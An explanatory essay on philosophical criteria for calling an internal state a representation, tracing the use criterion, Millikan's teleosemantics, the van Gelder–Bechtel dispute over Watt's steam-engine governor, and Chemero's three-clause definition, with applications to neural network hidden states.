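# When an internal state counts as a representation: Chemero's definition and its use for neural networks

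## Internal states, and what it means to call one a representation

In cognitive science and AI research, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists explain how a rat gets through a maze by supposing that its brain contains a representation of the maze. Engineers describe the numbers inside a neural network as representations of the pictures or sentences that go into it. Neither field has an agreed test for when the word applies. Under one very permissive test, any state that one part of a system produces and another part uses counts as a representation. The philosopher Anthony Chemero proposed a stricter definition that also involves a producer and a user, but argued that a state might satisfy it and still explain nothing.

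Most people learn what representation is from things outside the head, such as words, diagrams, road signs and maps. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon warn that problems arise when theorists apply assumptions from those cases to brains and AI systems. But the vocabulary comes from those cases, and it is easiest to learn from a map.

Suppose a visitor to Toronto uses a paper map to find a street. The paper and ink are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The *target* is what the map is about, the streets of Toronto. The *content* is what the map conveys about them, for instance that the visitor's street is the second on the left after the station. If the street is really the third on the left, the map is still about Toronto's streets, but its content is false. Philosophers call this *misrepresentation*, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists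 its possibility among the constraints that theorists widely accept. The map also has a *producer*, the cartographer who made it, and a *consumer*, the visitor whose route depends on it.

Whether something counts as a representation depends heavily on how its consumer uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines being able to use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. The ink still corresponds to the streets, but the streets make no difference to what happens to the milk. William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, describes the opposite case, in which driftwood washes up on an empty beach and happens to trace the route to a nearby lake. Intuitively, the driftwood represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map.

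### The use criterion, and what else passes it

The obvious difficulty with a map inside a head is who reads it. In a 1978 passage that Ramsey quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a representation needs an interpreter with comprehension, beliefs and goals. If that interpreter is inside the brain, the psychologist has a second mind to explain, presumably with its own inner maps and reader.

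In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use *internal state* for any measured state of a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation. The angle of a lever inside a machine and the activity of a brain cell are both internal states.

Under a permissive test, the *use criterion*, an internal state is a representation if one part of the system produces it and another part, the consumer, uses it. "Uses" means only that the consumer's behaviour depends on the state. The consumer can be a muscle or a valve, so the criterion doesn't require an inner observer and avoids Dennett's regress.

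Researchers can also test experimentally whether a state meets the criterion, because the criterion concerns causes. They can change the state from outside, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the supposed consumer behaves differently. Neuroscientists already work this way. Baker and colleagues cite experiments on a monkey's visual area MT, where cells respond to the direction of movement. Interfering with MT influences the monkey's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving, which is a large part of the case for saying that MT represents motion. The criterion also excludes some things, such as the rings in a tree stump. The rings correlate with the tree's age and a forester can count them, but nothing in the tree uses them, as the Open Encyclopedia points out.

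The use criterion may count too many things as representations. In a rear-wheel-drive car, the engine and gearbox turn a drive shaft, which turns the rear axle. One part produces the rotation, another part's behaviour depends on it, and the wheels stop if the shaft stops, so the rotation meets the criterion. One could say it represents engine speed, since in any given gear a mechanic could work out one from the other, but the axle turns only because of the force the shaft applies. The rotation also can't be false, because even a cracked shaft doesn't misrepresent anything.

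The heart is another example. Its squeezing makes the blood carry oxygen around the body, but Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, agrees with the philosopher Carolyn Price that it would be very odd to say that the heart tells the blood to do so. Ramsey's own examples include the firing pin of a gun, which on a loose enough account "represents" whether someone has pulled the trigger. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, agrees that this result is absurd but questions whether cognitive scientists ever held such a loose account.

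Adding a target to the definition doesn't obviously help. The AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed in 1980 that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that, by this definition, a beer can designate his dinner, because his digestion takes the beer as input and what it does next often depends on whether he has eaten.

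Ramsey argues that calling drive shafts representations would be misleading even if, as a defender could say, scientists are free to coin technical terms. He imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose representations are ordinary viruses and bacteria. These would help explain disease *as viruses and bacteria*, and calling them representations would only create the wrong expectations. People who hear that a system has representations expect, among other things, to be able to explain some of its mistakes by saying that it misrepresented the world.

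That seems right about viruses, but it is less decisive in general, because Ramsey's test is whether a state's role strikes us as recognisably representational, which he admits is a judgment call. People disagree, for example, about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals bacteria use to detect how crowded they are. The philosopher Robert Rupert, whom Ward cites, denies that a scientific notion of representation must answer to the everyday one. But the drive shaft clearly isn't a representation. Anyone who favours the use criterion must either add a condition that excludes the shaft or accept the critics' charge that "representation" has become an empty word for any link in a causal chain.

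### Three questions

Arguments about such cases often conflate three questions: whether a state represents anything, what it represents, and whether calling it a representation explains anything about how the system works.

Ramsey's compass example separates the question of whether something is a representation from the question of what it represents. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which is why it indicates north rather than, say, the temperature. But someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people steer by the compass. To know why the compass is a representational device at all, one has to know what it does for its user.

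Even when everyone agrees that a state represents something, it can be unclear what it represents. Certain cells early in the visual system respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that such a cell could represent an edge in the picture, the boundary between two real objects, or a fragment of a surface's texture. Showing that later brain areas use the cell's activity would not by itself decide among these. Accounting for error makes it even harder to determine what a state represents. If a horse in bad light sets off the state that dogs normally set off, we would like to say that the state misrepresents the horse as a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents *dog or horse in bad light*, and it is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

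Even if an internal state counts as a representation, calling it one may not help explain behavior. One explanation of how a fielder catches a ball is that the fielder estimates the ball's starting position and acceleration, computes where it will land, and goes there. Another, which the Open Encyclopedia takes from research on embodied cognition, is that the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, and so reaches the ball without calculating where it will land. A theorist could still find some state in the running fielder's visual system, note that the legs use it, and call it a representation of the ball's apparent motion. That may be correct, but it is unclear whether the label would tell us anything that the running rule does not.

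Ramsey once tried to discuss whether treating internal states as representations is useful for explanation without asking whether they really were representations. By 2007 he thought this had been a mistake. He argued that if treating a state as a representation explains nothing, that is normally because the state isn't functioning as one. Chemero keeps the two questions separate, and much of his position depends on being able to do so.

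### Hidden states in a neural network

A layered neural network is a calculation carried out in stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes networks of this kind as nodes, or units, that excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A unit that receives 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −1 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A common rule is to pass positive sums along unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so this unit's activation is 1.5. For a whole layer at once:

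h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b a list of constants (one added to each unit's sum), and f the rule. The result h is a new list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as a score for "cat" and another for "dog". The lists between the input and the output are the network's *hidden states*. A language model has more elaborate layers, but it also turns its input, a stretch of text, into successive hidden states and finally into a score for each possible next piece of text.

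Nobody sets the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and the first outputs are junk. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer (for a language model, the piece of text that actually came next), and expresses the size of the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight w, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

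w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples. At no point does anyone need to specify what a hidden unit should stand for. Training shapes the hidden states only through their effect on the output.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose later layers become sensitive to parts of objects. Engineers had previously designed such features themselves, and the main selling point of deep learning was that the network could find its own. Yann LeCun and colleagues therefore described the field's methods, in a well-known 2015 review, as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". In machine learning, then, a hidden state is a representation by definition, because the word just means the input in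 recoded form.

Baker and colleagues describe the loosest usage, on which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By this standard, a network's hidden layers represent its input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This usage is fine for engineering because it lets researchers ask whether a hidden state keeps everything the task needs and discards the rest, without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind.

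The loosest usage also doesn't allow for error. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so on the loosest usage there is no misrepresentation.

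This engineering sense is weaker than the use criterion because it requires no consumer. In a layered network the difference nearly disappears, since each layer's output is the next layer's input. A hidden state as a whole therefore meets the use criterion almost automatically, for much the same reason the drive shaft does. Yetman repeats Ramsey's complaint that researchers now call practically any causal intermediary between a network's input and output a representation. It is less certain that a particular piece of information in a hidden state meets the criterion, because an outside observer may be able to extract a fact about the input that the later layers don't use.

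Loose usage matters only when someone draws a large conclusion from it. Landau and Keren's main example is the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh's group found that as models get bigger and better, their hidden states become more alike, in that inputs with similar hidden states in one model increasingly have similar hidden states in another. They proposed that this happens because all the models approximate a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that the measurements concern representations in the engineering sense, while the conclusion requires states that are about the world and could be wrong about it. The measurements may also be unreliable. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the larger number of chance correlations in bigger models, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

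Chemero, a professor of philosophy and psychology at the University of Cincinnati, approached representation as a sceptic. His 1999 dissertation was entitled *How to be an Anti-Representationalist* (Chemero, 2025). Anti-representationalism is the view that cognitive science can do without representations. Chemero (2000) split it into an ontological thesis, that cognitive systems contain no representations, and an epistemological thesis, that good explanations of those systems need not mention any. He gave reasons to think the ontological thesis is false, but held that the epistemological one might turn out to be true. He adapted his definition of representation from Ruth Millikan, who sat on his dissertation committee. It requires that a state not only be used but also have a function and belong to a family of related states.

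## Millikan's consumers and the steam-engine governor, 1984 to 1998

Chemero based his definition partly on Ruth Millikan's theory of how states inside living things come to be about anything, which she set out in 1984 in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. He also drew on a dispute in the 1990s over whether an eighteenth-century device for controlling steam engines contains a representation.

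### What the consumer's success depends on

The use criterion requires only that a consumer's behaviour depend on a state. Millikan also requires the producer and the consumer to have a history of working together, through natural selection or learning. The content of the state that passes between them is whatever has to be true for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. "Normal" here means the way the job got done on the past occasions that explain why such consumers still exist, even if those occasions were rare.

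Millikan calls the job itself a *proper function*. Roughly, according to *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. A person's heart is for pumping blood because the person's ancestors had hearts that pumped blood, which is part of why the person has one. An item can also derive its function from the device that made it, if that device has the job of bringing about F and normally does so by making items like this one. Derived functions matter for representation because a brain can produce a state that no ancestor's brain produced.

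Since proper functions depend on history, an item can have one that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a defective can opener is still for opening cans. Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which an item's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. By that standard, clouds arguably have the function of making rain because they contribute rain to the water cycle, but a cloud that makes no rain hasn't failed at anything.

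Under this definition of function, if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would beat but have no proper function, because it isn't a copy of anything. By the same reasoning, nothing in the double's brain would represent anything. Millikan accepts the result about the heart and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. She says her theory is about what functions are, much as chemists' theory of water is about what water is, so it doesn't have to match what people would ordinarily say about an imaginary case.

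Frogs show how the theory works. A frog darts out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain cells in the frog's retina fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their part of the visual field. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the machinery that launches the tongue is the consumer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one finds the content of the signal between them by starting with the consumer's function. The tongue machinery is for getting food, because feeding ancestral frogs kept such machinery in existence. One then works out what the signal had to correspond to when the machinery did feed them. There had to be food at the place and time of the signal, so the content is roughly "frog food there now".

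Frogs in a laboratory will also eat BB pellets. *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, Chemero's 1994 review of her essays, uses this to explain how a representation can be false. The retina fires, the tongue darts out and the frog swallows the pellet, just as it would a fly. But frogs have this mechanism because their ancestors ate flies, not pellets. Pellets can therefore cause the signal without being part of its content, and a signal caused by a pellet is false. Millikan avoids the disjunction problem in the same way, because a state that represents the condition for its consumer's success is wrong whenever something else triggers it.

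A representation doesn't have to be reliable, just as sperm are for fertilising eggs even though most never do. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel (1998) gives the example of an instrument for detecting radiation leaks. Its alarms represent leaks even though there has never been a leak and every alarm has been false.

The theory also applies to signals between animals. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

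Function may not always settle what a state represents. Fred Dretske, who had a rival theory based on information, discussed ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection seems to have favoured both, since the bacteria found the sediment *by* following the field. Millikan's answer is to look at the consumer. Swimming along a field line helped the bacteria's ancestors only if there was less oxygen at the other end. That seems reasonable, but it works only for someone who already agrees that content is fixed by what the consumer needs and not by what the detector responds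 to.

Finally, Millikan requires a representation to belong to a family of related states. A honeybee returning from a patch of flowers dances at an angle to the vertical that corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. If the dance were ten degrees further from the vertical, the nectar would have to be ten degrees further from the sun's direction for the other bees to find it. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, imagines that no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. Such a dance would still have content, because the same rule covers it. Even the frog's signal belongs to a family, whose members differ in when and where they occur.

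In his review, Chemero agreed with Millikan that explanations of intentional action must refer to representations, but he objected that hers were too much like pictures. A picture is static, while an animal has to cope with a constantly changing world, and he thought that representing it must be an active process. A year later the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that some systems cope with constant change without representing anything.

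### How the governor works

Defenders of the view that minds compute with internal representations had often argued that it was hard to imagine what else minds could be doing. In his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, van Gelder replied with the example of the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills for use on steam engines.

Eighteenth-century cotton manufacturers wanted steam engines to run their machinery at a constant speed. But an engine speeds up when the steam pressure rises and slows down when it has more work to do. A throttle valve controls how much steam reaches the engine, so something has to keep adjusting the valve.

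Van Gelder first imagines a computational governor. It measures the speed of the engine's flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure must change and how far to move the valve, and moves the valve. Then it starts again. This governor contains symbols for speed and pressure, and it works by performing operations on them.

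Watt's governor does the same job with a few pieces of metal. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve and closes it as they rise, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

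Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, dθ/dt is how fast that angle changes, and d²θ/dt² is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is a constant for the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The other constants are g for gravity, l for the length of the arms, and r for the friction at the hinges. The equation's three terms describe how rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction resists their movement. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging.

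When the arms are steady, their velocity and acceleration are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. Below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

That equation treats the engine's speed as given. But the speed also depends on the valve, and therefore on θ, so a full description needs a second equation, for ω, that includes the valve setting. Van Gelder only outlines this equation. The two equations are *coupled*, meaning that each contains a quantity whose changes the other describes. Together they give a *dynamical explanation* of the governor, one that uses equations to describe how a system's variables change together over time. Neither equation has a symbol for a measurement, a comparison or an instruction.

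Van Gelder wanted to show what a non-computational theory of the mind might look like, not to claim that a governor was a mind. He gave an example from the psychology of decision making. On the standard account, a person works out the utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest. In James Townsend's model of eating, desires build up, subside once satisfied, and build up again. The person "decides" to eat when hungry, but no step in the model compares utilities.

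### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Bechtel thought that the governor works because the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder disagreed, although the two began from similar ideas of what a representation is. For van Gelder, a representation is a state that stands in for some other state of affairs, under some general scheme, and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards that state of affairs.

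Bechtel begins with Newell's definition of designation, which Ramsey later applied to his beer. For Newell, designation is always relative to a process, so a state might designate something for one mechanism and nothing for another. He also said it involves "action at a distance", because having the symbol is as good, for the process, as having the thing it designates. In the governor, the angle of the arms would designate the engine's speed, and the process is the linkage that moves the valve. The linkage doesn't touch the flywheel, but it responds to the arms, so the valve closes when the flywheel turns too fast.

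Used this way, Newell's definition is too broad, because a car's drive shaft also meets it. Nor does the definition require the designating state to be inside the system. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a psychologist who had long admired van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may be right about the governor and observes that patterns in light and sound also satisfy the definition. These patterns are specific to the events that produce them, so an animal that responds to the patterns is responding to the events.

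Bechtel's account is stricter than Newell's definition, because he agrees with Millikan that a state's function for its user makes it a representation. His best argument is that Watt needed the arms because a flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve by itself. The spindle and arms turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. Bechtel treats the flywheel, arms and valve as separate components that work by different physical principles, and he thinks that understanding how they work together requires seeing that the arms register the speed.

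This does distinguish the arms from the drive shaft. The axle needs the shaft's force, but any device whose position followed the engine's speed could do the arms' job. The governor can also go wrong in a way that resembles the frog's mistake. Suppose the connection between the flywheel and the spindle starts to slip. The arms drop even though the engine is running fast, so the valve opens and the engine runs faster still. We would naturally say that the arms misrepresent the engine's speed. Millikan's theory implies the same, because opening the valve when the arms are low keeps the engine steady only if the engine is slow. Van Gelder could reply that the slipping connection has only reduced n, and that the equations with the smaller n predict everything that happens next.

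That reply is close to van Gelder's first argument against Bechtel's view. Van Gelder argues that calling something a representation should help explain the system, and standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the word doesn't matter. He quotes van Gelder's own account, in which the arms rise as the wheel speeds up and so close the valve, and says that this already treats the arms as standing in for the speed. But that account only describes causes and effects, and a drive shaft could be described the same way. Pointing to the arms' purpose is a better answer, though Chemero later questioned whether even that adds anything once one has the equations.

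Van Gelder also argued that correlation alone doesn't make the angle a representation of the speed. Bechtel agrees, as would almost everyone. *What else could it be?* (2010), an earlier post on the same blog, points out that ice cream consumption is correlated with accidental deaths but doesn't represent them. Bechtel's claim depends on the valve's use of the correlation, and nothing comparable happens in the ice cream case.

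A more interesting argument is that the angle and the speed aren't properly correlated, because the arms take time to move. If the spindle in the example above suddenly slowed from 60 turns a minute to 50, the arms would start to fall, but at first they would still be at 60 degrees, the angle for the old speed, and the valve would respond to that angle. So the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, and a governor is needed because engines don't stay at a steady speed.

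Bechtel replies that representations often lag behind what they represent, and that while they do, they partly misrepresent it. This shows that the lag doesn't rule out representation, but calling the lag an error is strange. According to *What else could it be?*, the arms' slow response makes the valve move smoothly when the engine's speed changes abruptly. If so, the governor works well partly because its representation is usually a bit wrong, whereas a frog gains nothing from swallowing pellets.

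One might try to remove the error by rearranging van Gelder's equation:

(nω)² = [d²θ/dt² + r(dθ/dt) + (g/l) sin θ] / (cos θ sin θ)

Whenever the arms are off the vertical, their angle, velocity and acceleration together give the engine's exact speed, with no lag. But the linkage sets the valve by the angle alone. On a consumer-based theory, the extra information can't support the claim that the arms represent the exact current speed, because the consumer doesn't use it. It would be more accurate to say that they represent the approximate speed, or the speed a moment ago.

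Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other. The speed moves the arms, and the arms work the valve, which changes the speed. He concluded that this relationship was too subtle and complex to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel says he can't see why, since something can stand in for a thing it is coupled to and also help produce a response that changes that thing.

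Bechtel seems right about this. Suppose an aircraft's autopilot uses an altimeter to hold its height steady. The altitude and the reading continuously determine each other, the reading acting through the autopilot, yet nobody concludes that the altimeter doesn't represent altitude. Van Gelder's argument does show that "the angle represents the speed" is a very incomplete description of the governor, though an incomplete description can still be true. An engineer can work out from the coupled equations, but not from that description, whether the engine will settle down or surge back and forth after a change in load.

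Bechtel suspected that van Gelder and his allies were really objecting to one format of representation, the sentence-like symbols of classical computer models. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port had written in 1995 that states and trajectories of a dynamical system could have representational status, so long as the system's rules applied to numerical states and not to representations as such. If the dynamical approach requires only that, it could allow the governor's arms to represent speed. Bechtel claimed only that the governor contains a very simple representation, of the same low-level kind as the signals in a frog's retina, and he called it not particularly interesting.

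### A match is too easy to find

One possible argument that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed is that the two match in structure. Over the governor's working range, each steady speed goes with exactly one arm angle, and higher speeds go with larger angles. Mathematicians call a one-to-one match that preserves structure an *isomorphism*. Maps have something like this relation to streets, and Millikan requires it between a family of representations and the conditions they represent.

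Shea explains why finding an isomorphism proves so little. Two sets with the same number of members can always be paired off, usually in many ways. Four children and four adults in a music class can pair off in 24 ways. All 24 are equally good as mathematical objects, but only one puts each child with their own parent.

Adding structure doesn't help unless one says in advance *which* structure. Suppose the children sit in a circle, and f takes each child to the child on its left. Choose any pairing I of children with adults, however arbitrary. One can then define a matching function g on the adults:

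g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

Applying g to an adult y means finding the child paired with y, moving one child to the left, and taking the adult paired with that child. The structure of the children now corresponds perfectly to a structure on the adults, but only because g was defined to make it so. Requiring a match between two relations chosen beforehand, such as sitting to the left among the children and sitting to the left among the adults, is demanding. Shea concludes that in Millikan's theory function alone determines which match is the right one, so the ease of finding isomorphisms is no objection to her.

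Isomorphism by itself is open to serious objection as a test of representation. The angle of the governor's arms matches the engine's speed, but it also matches the height of the balls and the opening of the valve. Isomorphism is also symmetric. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) notes that if a picture is isomorphic to a rabbit, then the rabbit is isomorphic to the picture, although the rabbit doesn't represent the picture. If isomorphism were enough, the engine's speed would represent the angle of the arms.

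Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, used the governor dispute to argue that cognitive science had no workable test for representation. They took up Cliff and Noble's 1997 question of how anyone would recognise internal representations if evolution had produced a design that used them. They found the basic method, looking for an isomorphism, far too unconstrained. They concluded that without a test researchers could apply to an actual physical system, the argument between representationalists and their opponents was "a debate for the sake of appearance".

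Van Gelder and Bechtel agreed about every part of the governor and how it moves. Tonneau thinks they most likely had different conceptions of representation, which seems right given their arguments. Van Gelder counted usefulness in explanation as part of what makes something a representation, while Bechtel counted the role that a state plays for its user. Further measurements of the governor's arms therefore could not have changed either man's mind.

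In a passage that Tonneau quotes, Haselager and colleagues called for a more stringent definition of representation. Millikan's notion of function is one way to provide it, but whether a mechanism contains a representation then depends on why the mechanism exists as well as on how it now behaves. The governor's purpose is easy to find out, because Watt was trying to keep an engine at a constant speed. Researchers have to reconstruct an evolved mechanism's purpose from its history, and Cliff and Noble's question was about evolved mechanisms.

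## Chemero's definition, clause by clause, 1999 to 2009

By 2003, when Haselager and colleagues complained that cognitive science had no workable test for representation, Chemero had been offering a definition for four years. It appeared in a 1999 conference paper that he wrote with Douglas Eck, a colleague at Indiana University. Chemero again gave a *teleological* definition, one that defines representations by what they are for, in the 2000 paper that split anti-representationalism into two theses. A later version is in his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, and a blog post, *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), reproduces it. According to the book, a feature X of a system S is a representation for S if and only if it meets three conditions:

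- R1: X stands between a producer and a consumer that "have been standardized to fit one another".
- R2: X has the function of adapting the consumer to some aspect A of the environment, so that S acts in a way that suits A. This holds even when A "is not the case".
- R3: X has variants, and their function is to adapt the consumer to matching variants of A.

Chemero and Eck had worded R2 slightly differently in *An Exploration of Representational Complexity Via Coupled Oscillator Systems*. They used Millikan's term "proper function" where the book has "function", and didn't include the phrase about A not being the case.

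### What each clause requires

R1 adds to the use criterion that the producer and consumer must fit each other because of their history. The frog's retina and tongue evolved together, and so did the bee that dances and the bees that follow the dance. In some old cars, by contrast, the radio ticks whenever the indicator is flashing. The indicator circuit produces pulses of current, and the radio's behaviour depends on them, as switching the indicator off confirms. The pulses therefore meet the use criterion, but they fail R1 because nobody built the indicator and the radio to work together.

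The history doesn't need to involve a designer. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved control networks for robots, selecting them only for success at a task. One robot evolved to track targets. *Chemero 2009 chapter 4 dynamical stance* (2011), a post on the same blog, applies Chemero's definition to it. The nodes that receive visual input are the producers, the activity they cause in some intermediate nodes is the representation, and three other nodes that affect the motors are the consumers. Nobody assigned these roles, but selection for good tracking made the nodes fit one another.

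R2 narrows the use criterion the most. Chemero and Eck explain that a representation represents what the world would have to be like for the consumer's behaviour to be appropriate. This idea is Millikan's, and it requires some condition in the world that the consumer's behaviour has to suit.

A car's drive shaft fails this clause. The gearbox and the axle fit one another by design, so the shaft's rotation passes R1. But the rotation's function is to turn the axle, and the axle can turn properly whatever the world is like. The definition excludes the shaft only on a sympathetic reading, though, because Chemero and Eck never define "adapt". One could say that the rotation adapts the axle to the speed of the engine, although that stretches the word, since the engine just forces the axle round.

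A state can have a function and still fail R2. Tonneau repeats an example in which Ramsey plants a tree in his backyard for the shade. The length of the tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, and Ramsey planted the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow only to keep cool. If he had put up a sundial instead, the function of its shadow would be to get him to lunch on time, and the shadow could show the wrong time if he had set the dial up badly.

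R3 requires representations to form a system. The honeybee's dance meets it because a dance at another angle would send the other bees in another direction. A simpler species might have only one dance, which sends the others out to search at random. That dance would meet R1 and R2, with a content like "there is nectar about", but no variants of it would match different locations of the nectar. Whether it fails R3 depends on what counts as a variant. Millikan counts the time and place of a signal as ways it can vary, and one of Chemero and Eck's own examples of content, "downbeat-here-now", suggests that they might too. In that case a dance today and a dance tomorrow are variants, and R3 excludes very little that R2 doesn't. A demand for variants wouldn't exclude the drive shaft either, since the shaft turns at different speeds when the engine does. The definition therefore relies mostly on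 R2 to exclude things that aren't representations.

### More than use, and sometimes less

Chemero's definition differs from the use criterion, and a state can meet either one without meeting the other. For Baker and colleagues, whether a system "actually uses" a state depends on the state's downstream causal effects, which may appear in behaviour at once or only later, through memory. The radio, the drive shaft and the tree's shadow would all pass an experimental test for such effects, but they fail Chemero's definition, which one can tell only by knowing what the parts are for.

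The definition also admits some states that the use criterion rejects. Suppose the linkage on a steam engine's governor rusts solid, so that the valve stays where it is whatever the arms do. Nothing now depends on the angle of the arms, so the angle fails the use criterion. But the arms still have the function of controlling the valve, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. By Chemero and Eck's definition, the angle therefore still represents the engine's speed. They accept this consequence because they hold that a representation keeps its content even when its producer or consumer fails to work properly.

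The definition doesn't mention information or correlation. Baker and colleagues consider carrying information the most basic feature that people associate with representations, and a state that carries no information about a thing would hardly seem to represent it. Chemero and Eck instead follow Millikan and ask only what the state is for.

### The governor passes

In a working governor, the angle of the arms meets all three conditions. The turning spindle produces the angle, the linkage and valve consume it, and Watt made these parts to fit one another. The angle's function is to adapt the valve to the engine's speed, and it keeps that function even when a slipping connection means the angle no longer matches the speed. The angle also matches the height of the balls, but the valve doesn't have to be adapted to that height, so the target under R2 is the speed. Other angles correspond to other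 speeds, as R3 requires.

Chemero concluded that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. He thus sided with Bechtel against van Gelder, even though van Gelder had co-directed his dissertation (Chemero, 2025). The governor therefore can't serve as a model of how a cognitive system could work without representations. Chemero also argued that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to van Gelder's equations, but one could accept that the angle is a representation without accepting this.

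*Chemero 2009 chapter 4 dynamical stance*, a post sympathetic to doing without representations, doubts that a representational account of the governor makes any sense. It also raises the worry that Chemero's definition is so broad that it starts to lose its explanatory value. That may be right, but Chemero wanted a definition that his opponents would recognise as theirs. They disagreed about whether a representation must be able to do its job when the thing it represents is gone, so he had to take a position on that question.

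### Contact, decoupling and absence

The governor's arms work only while the engine turns the spindle, and they fall when it stops. A memory of a friend, by contrast, can guide what someone does long after the friend has left the room. Many philosophers think that only states like the memory count as representations.

Chemero's book defines three terms for this dispute. A representation is in *constant causal contact* with its target if the target is causing the representation whenever the representation is present in the system. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Chemero and Eck discuss, gave the example of a group of neurons in a rat's brain that carry information about the position of its head. Clark saw no reason to think these neurons could function without a constant stream of signals from the rat's body. A representation is *decouplable* if it can, at least sometimes, perform its function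 when it isn't in constant causal contact with its target. A target is *absent* if it has no local causal effects while the representation of it is present. Chemero and Eck's examples of absent targets are the reader's grandmother and a number.

A target can be out of contact while still present. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the arm take time to reach the brain, so for a few milliseconds the brain has no current information about where the arm is. During that time the arm is still there and still affecting things nearby.

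*Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* reads "is not the case" in R2 to mean that some decoupling must be possible. This seems to be a mistake, because the governor's arms can't regulate an engine that isn't moving them. If R2 required decoupling to be possible, Chemero should have concluded that the arms' angle was not a representation. It makes more sense to read the phrase as allowing for error, as when a pellet sets off the frog's signal.

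The demand for decoupling goes back to a 1991 essay by the philosopher John Haugeland. He proposed that a system with representations must coordinate its behaviour with things that are not always "reliably present" to it. It does this by having something else stand in for them, as part of a general scheme that allows for related states. Chemero and Eck point out that Haugeland spent only two of the essay's twenty-seven pages on representation in general and called his remarks dogmatic and sketchy, but others came to treat them as a definition.

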